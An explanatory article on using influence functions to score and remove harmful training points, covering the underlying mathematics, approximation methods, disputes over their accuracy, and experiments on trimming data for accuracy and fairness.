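# Removing Harmful Training Data with Influence Scores, and How Far Repeated Removal Can Improve a Model

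## Harmful training points and the test of removing them

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer gives a training program thousands of emails labeled "spam" or "not spam", and the program adjusts the filter until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Most of the examples make the filter better at sorting emails outside the training data, but some make it worse, meaning that the same program would have produced a better filter without them. An influence score estimates how the model's errors on unseen data would change if one training example were absent. Trimming means deleting the examples with bad scores and retraining on the rest.

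Bad data is common enough to make removing it worthwhile. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected error rates from engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, raise a similar concern about modern data sets, which often come from the internet unchecked.

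### Training, and three sets of data

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Logistic regression, the classifier in most of the small experiments below, has one weight per input feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. With two features and two classes, the border between the classes is a straight line. A neural network stacks many such operations and can have billions of parameters.

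The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. It is close to zero if the model gives the right label a high probability, and large if it gives it a low one. Write $z$ for an example, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

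Training usually minimizes the loss by following gradients. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each training point contributes its own gradient, which moves the parameters toward values that lower the loss on that point. At the minimum, these contributions cancel out. A training point is harmful if its contribution makes the trained model worse on data outside the training set.

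A large enough model can reach a very low training loss by memorizing, so the training loss is a poor guide to quality. Practitioners therefore hold back a validation set and a test set. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation loss to compute influence scores and choose what to remove, and use the test set only to report results. The test set must be separate because removals chosen by their effect on the validation set partly fit that set's quirks, which makes the validation loss lower than the loss on new data would be. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) compute scores on the validation set and report results on the test set for their four real-world data sets.

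### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to find out whether a point does harm is to train without it. Let $\hat\theta_{-z}$ be the parameters that come out of training on everything except $z$, and let $L(V,\theta)$ be the loss on the validation set $V$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$L(V,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(V,\hat\theta),$$

the loss without the point minus the loss with it. If the difference is negative, the model does better without $z$, and $z$ is harmful.

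Ten numbers from an old drug trial, which Hampel reanalyzed, illustrate this test. Each is the difference, in hours, between the extra sleep a patient got from one sleeping drug and from another. The smallest is 0.0, the largest is 4.6, and the other eight lie between 0.8 and 2.4. Let the model be a single parameter, the mean, which is 1.58, and suppose that the one validation patient has a difference of 1.3. The squared error is then 0.078. Without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24 and the error to 0.003, so the leave-one-out effect is about −0.075 and the 4.6 is harmful. Without the 0.0, the mean rises to 1.76 and the error to 0.208, so the 0.0, which offsets the 4.6, is helpful. If the validation patient's difference were 3.0 instead, deleting the 4.6 would raise the error by about 1.07 and deleting the 0.0 would lower it by about 0.47. With the same training data, the 4.6 would then be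 helpful and the 0.0 harmful.

This takes a minute with ten numbers, but a real model needs one training run per point, plus one on the full set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images in a common split, so it would need 55,001 runs. Neural networks also start from random parameters and go through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one deletion. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a training set of $n$ points needs on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the acceptable error in each estimate, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

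For linear regression there is an exact way around all this. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured a point's influence by how far the fitted coefficients move upon its deletion, and showed that one fit on the full data already contains the answer. With $X$ as the table of inputs and $x_i$ as the inputs of point $i$, the coefficients with and without the point differ by

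$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\, r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual, or how far the fit misses the point, and $h_i$ is the leverage, or how strongly the point can pull the fit toward itself because of its position. A large residual alone does not make a point influential. In Cook's example, which uses employment figures for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual relative to its expected spread, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients much further. Cook's measure also does not show whether deleting a point improves the model, which has to be checked on held-out data.

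### From robust statistics to trimming

Cook's diagnostics developed alongside robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot badly distort. Hampel introduced the influence curve to that field in a 1968 thesis and treated it fully in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). The curve is essentially a derivative, the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a little weight at a given value. Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" as a basis for deletion diagnostics. The data sets in that literature were small, often a few dozen observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the derivative to modern classifiers, including neural networks, using approximations that made it practical to compute. In 2024 Chhabra and colleagues based a rule for deleting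 training points on the resulting influence scores. In October 2025 Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, asked how far repeated deletion can improve a classifier, and scored every training point separately for each class.

Leave-one-out retraining remained the standard for checking influence estimates. Koh and Liang took one misclassified MNIST digit and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, then deleted each image in turn and retrained. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, their correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the network had only 2,616 parameters, was trained on a tenth of the training images, and was retrained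 each time from the already trained parameters, which avoids the variation from a new random start.

### Which sign means harm

An influence score here estimates a point's leave-one-out effect, the validation loss without the point minus the validation loss with it. Negative scores mark harmful points and positive scores mark helpful ones. Chhabra and colleagues, Nahin and colleagues, and *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) all use this sign convention, and the last of these applies the same formula to reinforcement learning.

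Koh and Liang's basic score has the opposite sign. It measures how test loss changes as a training point's weight increases, so a positive score marks a harmful point. Removing a point changes its weight by $-1/n$, so multiplying the score by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removal. Papers still use different sign conventions. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), positive scores mark harmful points. When the model mistook a handwritten 4 for a 2, training images of similar-looking 2s had positive scores. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, reversed Koh and Liang's sign but computed the loss against the model's predicted label, whether or not it was correct. A positive score in their paper marks an example that supports the prediction, which is harmful if the prediction is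 wrong. Using one paper's scoring code with another's removal rule can therefore delete the most helpful points.

### Four kinds of harmful point

**Wrong labels** are the clearest example of harmful training data, because they push the model toward mistakes and removing them loses nothing useful. Koh and Liang simulated them by flipping the labels of a random 10% of a set of 4,147 emails. They found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of self-influence (a training point's influence on its own loss) than by checking those with the highest training loss first.

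**Points from another distribution** can be harmful even when their labels are correct. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left three returns among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of those errors, chosen at random, the four remaining children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned were strongly harmful and the fourth was strongly helpful. All four records were accurate, but they were a badly skewed sample of children. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being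 a child.

**Planted points** come from an attacker. In the attacks that Chhabra and colleagues tried to counter, the attacker picks targets and places extra training points close to them with the opposite label. Such points may look odd on inspection, but they need not. Koh and Liang altered a single training image out of 1,800, too slightly for the eye to notice and with its label intact, and this was enough to flip the prediction on 335 of 591 test images that the classifier had previously got right. (They attacked each test image separately.)

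**Correctly labeled points that the model cannot fit** are a difficult case. Nahin and colleagues built a set of 700 correctly labeled points in two classes that no straight line can separate. Logistic regression can only draw a straight border, so fitting some of these points means misclassifying others. Points that helped one class harmed the other, and the points with the largest scores were near the model's border, including some that a straight line was bound to misclassify. The problem here is the model, and a more flexible one might fit the same points without misclassifying others.

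The score is not enough to tell which of these kinds a point belongs to, and what to do next depends on the kind. Some anomalies are rare but genuine cases, and a model that never trains on them may fail when they come up. Hammoudeh and Lowd's claim that anomalous training points degrade a model's general performance whatever their cause therefore seems too broad. *DiffInf* (2026) provides some evidence on this from a facial-expression task. Deleting the images with high self-influence gave an accuracy of 93.42%, while correcting such images with an image generator gave 94.24%. The gap is small, but it suggests that deletion discards useful information.

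### Harm to which model, and on which data?

Chhabra and colleagues note that the same point can help one type of model and hurt another. Koh and Liang illustrate this with two classifiers trained on photographs of dogs and fish and tested on a photograph of a fish. The first compared images more or less pixel by pixel, and the training fish that resembled the test photograph mostly helped, while the dogs mostly harmed. The second was a large neural network in which only the last layer was trained, and some of the most helpful training images for the same fish were dogs. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that a point's influence can also depend on the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed.

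The validation set matters just as much, as the sleep data showed. If the hospital's validation set had contained no children, the scores would have given little warning about the three harmful records. The choice of measure also matters. Chhabra and colleagues can replace the loss with a fairness gap between two groups, and on a toy set of 150 training points, most points helped accuracy while most harmed fairness. A list of harmful points is therefore hard to reuse in another project.

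### One round of trimming

Nahin and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps, which they ran on 600 artificial points, 70 of them with flipped labels:

1. Train the model on the current training set.
2. Compute an influence score for every training point.
3. Remove points with negative scores. Nahin and colleagues removed those with negative scores for both classes; Chhabra and colleagues use one overall score and a budget, the largest number of points that may go.
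4. Retrain on what is left.

Each round takes two training runs plus the scoring, while leave-one-out retraining would have taken 601 runs on this set. The retrained model can then be the starting point for another round.

Step 4 is necessary because each score estimates the effect of removing one point, while step 3 usually removes many together. The scores therefore cannot show whether the round was worthwhile, but the retrained model's held-out loss can. Chhabra and colleagues also compare their trimmed models with models that lost the same number of points at random, to see what effect a smaller training set would have had anyway.

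## How an influence function scores a training point

Trimming is practical only if a practitioner can score every training point without retraining the model for each one. An influence function does this with a derivative. Deleting a point reduces its weight in the average training loss from $1/n$ to zero. The method calculates how fast the best parameters change as the weight begins to shrink, and assumes that they keep changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

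### From a small change in weight to a score

Write $J(\theta)$ for the average training loss, and suppose that point $z$ loses an amount $\epsilon$ of its weight. Training then looks for

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[J(\theta)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the original model, and $\epsilon=1/n$ gives the model without $z$. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the score this way.

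The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Because the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

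Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. By the chain rule, the validation loss changes at the rate $\nabla L(V,\hat\theta)^\top\, d\hat\theta/d\epsilon$. Multiplying this rate by the point's full weight, $1/n$, gives the influence score:

$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(V,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

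Many papers leave out the $1/n$, which rescales all the scores and changes neither their order nor their signs.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the gradient of $z$, which is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises. Training on $z$ kept the parameters from moving in that direction, so removing $z$ lets them move slightly that way. A point the model already fits almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, so its score is close to zero, while a badly fitted outlier can have a very large score.

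The inverse Hessian determines how far this pull moves the parameters. They hardly move in directions of high curvature, where moving would sharply raise the loss on the other training points, but the same pull moves them a long way in directions those points barely constrain. The validation gradient then shows whether the movement makes the model worse on held-out data (a positive score) or better (a negative one).

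The inverse Hessian can change whether a training point scores as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Including it changed the scores of many of the 7s to harmful.

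The validation gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training point, so a program can multiply them once and reuse the result. Scoring each training point then requires one gradient and one dot product.

### Six numbers and one outlier

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on a point $z$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The training points are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0, so the best fit is their mean, 1.5. The only validation point is 1.02.

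The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H=1$. The validation gradient is $1.5-1.02=0.48$, and the gradient of a training point $z$ is $1.5-z$. The score is therefore $\tfrac16\times0.48\times(1.5-z)$, or $0.08\,(1.5-z)$.

| Training point | Influence score | Actual change in validation loss after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.072 | +0.103 |
| 0.8 | +0.056 | +0.077 |
| 1.0 | +0.040 | +0.053 |
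| 1.2 | +0.024 | +0.031 |
| 1.4 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| 4.0 | −0.200 | −0.115 |

Only the point 4.0 has a negative score. Retraining without it moves the fit to 1.0, and the validation loss falls from 0.1152 to 0.0002. The scores have the right signs and rank the points correctly, but their sizes are inaccurate. The predicted fall of 0.2 for 4.0 is impossible, because the loss started at 0.1152 and cannot drop below zero.

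Most of this gap comes from treating the validation loss as a straight line. Its slope is 0.48 at the old fit of 1.5 but flattens as the fit approaches 1.02. At a constant slope of 0.48, moving the fit by 0.5 would lower the loss by 0.24. The flattening reduces that drop by 0.125, to 0.115.

A smaller error works in the other direction. The score is calculated as if the fit moves by only $2.5/6\approx0.417$, because it keeps the curvature that 4.0 contributed to the training loss. The leverage term in Cook's formula corrects this, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) builds a similar correction into the score. For the five helpful points, the two errors add up and make every score too small, because deleting one of these points moves the fit away from 1.02, and the validation loss gets steeper as it moves.

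The derivative is correct for a small enough change in weight. If the point 4.0 loses a tenth of its weight, the formula predicts a fall of 0.020, and the true fall is 0.0194. Predicting the effect of removing the point entirely means extrapolating from the derivative. That extrapolation is large with six points but very small with 55,000, because each point then carries so little of the total weight.

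### Conditions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), that training has reached this point, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three conditions, but large neural networks generally meet none. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that these networks have many equally good optima and that training usually stops at parameters that are not an optimum. The Hessian may then have directions with zero or negative curvature. Inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero where the curvature is zero, and nearly zero curvature can produce very large scores. Negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, which could make a helpful point look harmful.

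The Hessian's size is a separate problem. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes at 32-bit precision, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Scoring a simpler model can avoid both problems. A practitioner runs every input through the trained network, takes the outputs of its next-to-last layer (the embedding) as fixed features, and fits a logistic regression to them. This linear surrogate has a convex loss and a small Hessian. *IMU* (2025), which is about making trained models forget particular data, likewise computes influence at the classifier level to avoid inverting the full Hessian. However, the scores describe the surrogate, so they will miss any damage a training point did by distorting the embedding. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*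 (2025) warns that freezing layers saves computation without making the estimates more accurate.

Computing scores for the network itself requires two changes to the Hessian. First, the Hessian is usually replaced by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. For common losses, this matrix has no negative curvature. Second, damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. With $\lambda=0.001$, the inverse multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature 0.0001 by about 900 instead of 10,000. A very large $\lambda$ outweighs the curvature, so the score becomes roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients, much like one term of TracIn.

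### Approximating the inverse

These repairs make the inverse exist, but computing it for a large network still requires an efficient method. **LiSSA**, which Koh and Liang used, replaces the division with repeated multiplication. To divide a number $v$ by a curvature $c$ between 0 and 1, start with $r=v$ and keep replacing $r$ with $v+(1-c)\,r$. For $v=1$ and $c=0.5$, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2. With matrices, each step takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing the Hessian. LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions, where the curvature is close to zero. For $v=1$ and $c=0.001$, the answer is 1,000, but a thousand steps reach only about 632. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, write that LiSSA typically needs hundreds to thousands of steps. Estimating the curvature from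 random samples of the data also adds noise.

**DataInf** (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated steps. It replaces the Hessian with an average of simple matrices, one for each training point. Inverting the average takes a lot of computation, but each single matrix has a simple formula for its inverse, so DataInf inverts the matrices first and then averages the results. This only approximates the inverse of the average. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is about 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, which adapts a large model by training only small added matrices.

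In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Amiri (2025) flipped 20% of the training labels, adapted a language model with LoRA, and compared how well such methods found the flipped labels. Over four data sets, the exact formula averaged 0.81, DataInf 0.80 and LiSSA 0.56. Leaving out the Hessian gave 0.70, so a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can do worse than using none. On one data set, DataInf reached 0.93 and the exact formula only 0.80, so success at finding wrong labels is an imperfect measure of how closely a method approximates the score.

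**EK-FAC** ignores the curvature between different layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has $10^{12}$ entries. EK-FAC approximates this block with two matrices of a million entries each, which are easy to invert. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The simpler version, K-FAC, stops there and in effect assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. EK-FAC also measures how much the gradients actually vary along each of the directions given by the two matrices, and corrects the curvature accordingly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

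A more accurate inverse might not give better scores, because many of the method's other assumptions fail. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Hessians Matter* that it consistently gave better scores, and that most of the loss in score quality came from errors in the curvature values that EK-FAC corrects. But they used small networks trained on about 1,600 images of 8 by 8 pixels. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the same correction in language models and used K-FAC, which lacks it. However, they compressed the gradients, which may have hidden a difference.

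### The fragility dispute

Koh and Liang's good result on a small convolutional network did not show whether the scores would work for other networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested this first on Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so any errors in the scores could not come from a bad approximation of its inverse.

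Basu and colleagues compared the ranking of training points by score with the ranking by actual retraining. They measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without. Widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network eight layers deep also lowered it considerably. These figures come from a single test flower and at most 25 training flowers, so the exact values mean little. But the retraining started from the already trained parameters, which should have made the two rankings more likely to agree. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, even the leave-one-out results were noisy.

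Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper attributes part of the effect to the design of the evaluation.

In their 2022 reply, Bae and colleagues accepted that the scores often fail to predict retraining in neural networks, and asked what they predict instead. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

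- Retraining normally starts from random parameters and can end up at a different optimum, while a derivative describes only the neighborhood of the trained parameters.
- Damping acts like a penalty for moving away from those parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining without a point also shows the effect of training for longer.
- The score extrapolates along a straight line.
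- LiSSA and similar methods compute the inverse only roughly.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The other three mean that the formula answers a different question from the one that leave-one-out retraining answers. Bae and colleagues named the quantity that it does estimate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on input $x_i$, it is

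$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$D_i$ is zero if the prediction for point $i$ stays the same, and it grows as the prediction changes. To model unlearning $z$, the PBRF starts from the trained network and raises the loss on $z$ while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to their original values.

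Bae and colleagues tested which quantity the scores track by deleting 20 random training images of handwritten digits, one at a time, for each of five networks. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change each procedure produced.

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
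| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, most of the figures for retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. Even the −0.55 comes with a rank correlation of 0.01, so one or two images probably produced it. This test was also harder than Koh and Liang's, because it used random digit images, which have almost no effect for a score to predict, whereas Koh and Liang picked the 100 images with the largest scores. The match with the PBRF is still strong, and Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile.

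Someone who wants a list of suspicious examples to inspect can get it from the PBRF, because a wrongly labeled image conflicts with the network's other predictions whether or not anyone retrains. Trimming, however, ends in retraining, often from a random start, so the first column of the table is the relevant one. Those figures give little reason to trust the score of a single, ordinary point in a deep network.

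### Accuracy in recent tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely supports this diagnosis. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies the starting point of retraining and incomplete training as two large sources of error. It suggests averaging over several trained models to reduce the error from the starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the original form of the score performs poorly in practice.

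Influence scores can be inaccurate even for highly influential points. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the 30 most influential points for each of three image classifiers, two trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and retrained without each point. The influence-function estimates correlated only weakly with the retraining results. They were presenting a rival method, which follows a point's effect through the training steps and does not assume convexity, so they had a reason to want the baseline to look weak.

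Sindlinger and colleagues checked the scores by removing groups of sentences instead of single points. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces), once with and once without all the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. For test items that only the model with the full data got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences showed the pattern or supported the fact. With the best methods, up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a standard keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best methods reached at most 35%.

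Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris but not France. So the scores picked up real signals, but often not the ones a person would have looked for. The experiment looked at helpful sentences, so it is only indirect evidence about harmful ones.

### Scores that change between training runs

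A score computed from one trained network also depends on random details of that training run. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of a 1. The first of these images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and a third method each picked noticeably different sets of influential points when the random seed changed. Someone who removes data using scores from one run may therefore delete points they would have kept using scores from another.

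Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how deleting a training point changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, deleting one point shifted the average prediction the most. Deleting a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, which a score for the average effect would not show. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run step by step, even if the loss is not convex. This may explain why the scores are useful in networks that violate the original assumptions behind influence functions.

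Panda and colleagues turn influence into a statistical test, in which a training point counts as influential if deleting it changes the result by more than training randomness alone would. They point out that a point's average effect can mislead. Suppose that deleting one point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but someone who retrains once should delete the first point, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model gains more from deleting the second.

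The f-INE score, $\mu$, measures how easily one could tell training runs that include the point from runs that don't. A value of 0 means the runs look alike, and a value of 2 means they differ as much as two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. Hundreds of retraining runs would take too much compute, so f-INE estimates $\mu$ during a single run. After each pass through the data, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the point and one that does not. It then subtracts an auxiliary model's signal to remove shared trends and measures how far apart the two sets of results are. The method uses no Hessian, so it is closer to TracIn than to influence functions.

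On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, f-INE found the errors slightly better than influence functions did and about as well as TracIn. Its advantage was clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Panda and colleagues fine-tuned on data with 50 planted instructions biased against Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less, relative to their size, across three training runs.

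These results show that f-INE is steadier and better at finding planted examples, but they don't show that deletion improves a model. The method also estimates variation between runs from variation within one run, though Panda and colleagues acknowledge that successive measurements in a run are not independent. Retraining with and without the suspected points, using several random seeds, is the more direct check.

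## The rule of removing points with negative scores

Chhabra and colleagues tested their trimming rule mainly on logistic regression, where the scores are accurate. On their toy set of 150 training points, they deleted 125 points one at a time, and the scores ranked these deletions almost exactly as retraining did (a rank correlation of 0.99). If the rule fails on such a model, errors in the individual scores are probably not the cause.

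### The algorithm

In a round of trimming, the rule sorts the training points from the most negative score to the most positive and removes the first $\min(b,b')$ points, where $b$ is the budget and $b'$ is the number of negative scores. With 40 negative scores and a budget of 100, it removes 40 points. Scoring took Chhabra and colleagues between about 2 and 85 seconds on four data sets with 18,000 to 62,497 training points. Data Shapley, a rival score that requires repeated retraining, took 11.2 hours on one of these data sets.

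Chhabra and colleagues also applied the rule to fairness and robustness. For fairness, they based the scores on the demographic parity gap, the difference in average predicted probability between two groups, such as men and women. For robustness, they used the loss on validation points that an attacker had altered to cross the model's decision boundary.

### Larger gains in fairness than in accuracy

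On the toy set, removing up to ten points improved accuracy, fairness and robustness on the validation set. The main test used four real data sets: Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000), Bank (whether a client will take out a term deposit), CelebA (whether the person in a photograph is smiling) and Jigsaw Toxicity (whether an online comment is toxic). Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training points and measured the results on the test sets. Accuracy rose clearly only on Bank, by 10%. Fairness improved more, especially where the fairness gap had been large, and accuracy on attacked points rose on all four data sets. Removing random points improved neither fairness nor accuracy on attacked points.

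Chhabra and colleagues suspect that logistic regression was already close to its best accuracy on the other three data sets, because the scores of the removed points shrank quickly toward zero along the sorted list. The formula gives a reason to expect this, since every score contains the gradient of the chosen measure at the trained parameters. Training minimizes the training loss, so if the validation data resemble the training data, the gradient of the validation loss is also close to zero. Training does not minimize the fairness gap, so the gap's gradient can be large.

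The robustness gains are probably less useful than they look. The attack flips every prediction by moving each point straight across the model's decision boundary. Trimming moved the boundary, which left many of the attacked toy points on the correct side and raised accuracy on them from 0.01 to 0.42. But the attack works against any linear classifier, so an attacker who knew the retrained model could move the points across the new boundary and flip every prediction again.

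Other work supports removing data to improve fairness. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* removes the training points that most reduce accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. The method raised that group's accuracy more than standard methods did, and it removed fewer points than balancing the groups would have.

Chhabra and colleagues also tested the rule against attackers who try to make a model unfair by adding points equal to 10% of the training set. In one attack, the attackers choose targets at random, and in the other, they choose the targets that increase bias the most. The rule could remove at most 10% of the training data. Each cell gives the parity gap (zero is best), then the accuracy.

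| | German (credit) | Compas (reoffending) | Drug (drug use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.117 / 0.670 | −0.281 / 0.652 | 0.371 / 0.668 |
| Random attack | −0.029 / 0.655 | −0.060 / 0.630 | 0.225 / 0.657 |
| Random attack, then trimming | 0.000 / 0.650 | −0.082 / 0.643 | 0.090 / 0.616 |
| Targeted attack | 0.268 / 0.665 | 0.168 / 0.652 | 0.501 / 0.665 |
| Targeted attack, then trimming | 0.005 / 0.650 | 0.048 / 0.654 | 0.142 / 0.657 |

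The targeted attack widened the gap on German and Drug, and trimming then reduced it to well below its original size. The random attack moved the gap closer to zero on all three data sets, so there was no added unfairness to undo. Trimming lowered accuracy in four of the six cases, by up to four percentage points. Every trimmed model was fairer than the model before the attack, so the rule seems to reduce the gap directly, whether or not it finds the planted points. Chhabra and colleagues say that finding those points was not the goal.

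Accuracy improved more when many labels were wrong. In an online test, data arrived in ten batches, and a third of the labels in each batch were flipped. Flipped labels are a simpler kind of error than the human mistakes in data sets such as CIFAR-10N. For each batch, Chhabra and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression, scored the points and removed up to 10% of them. This improved accuracy for two types of linear classifier on every data set except Bank, the only one with a clear gain in the main test. The models improved even though most of the wrong labels remained, since removing 10% of the points eliminates less than a third of them.

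### Why even clean data have negative scores

Suppose training has reached the exact minimum of the average loss, without a penalty on the parameters, so that the gradients of the individual training points cancel out. The score multiplies each of these gradients by the same vector, so the scores add up to zero too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \text{score}(z_i)=\frac1n\,\nabla L(V,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)=0.$$

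Some scores are therefore negative, however good the data are, unless every score is zero. *Less Is Better* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) states this result as a lemma. Intuitively, reducing every point's weight by the same small fraction scales down the training loss without moving its minimum. The proof works for any matrix in place of $H^{-1}$, so it also covers approximations such as EK-FAC, as long as the matrix is the same for every point.

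In the earlier example with six numbers, the five positive scores add up to 0.200 and the outlier, 4.0, has a score of −0.200. The actual effects of removing each point add up to about +0.16, so only the estimates sum to zero.

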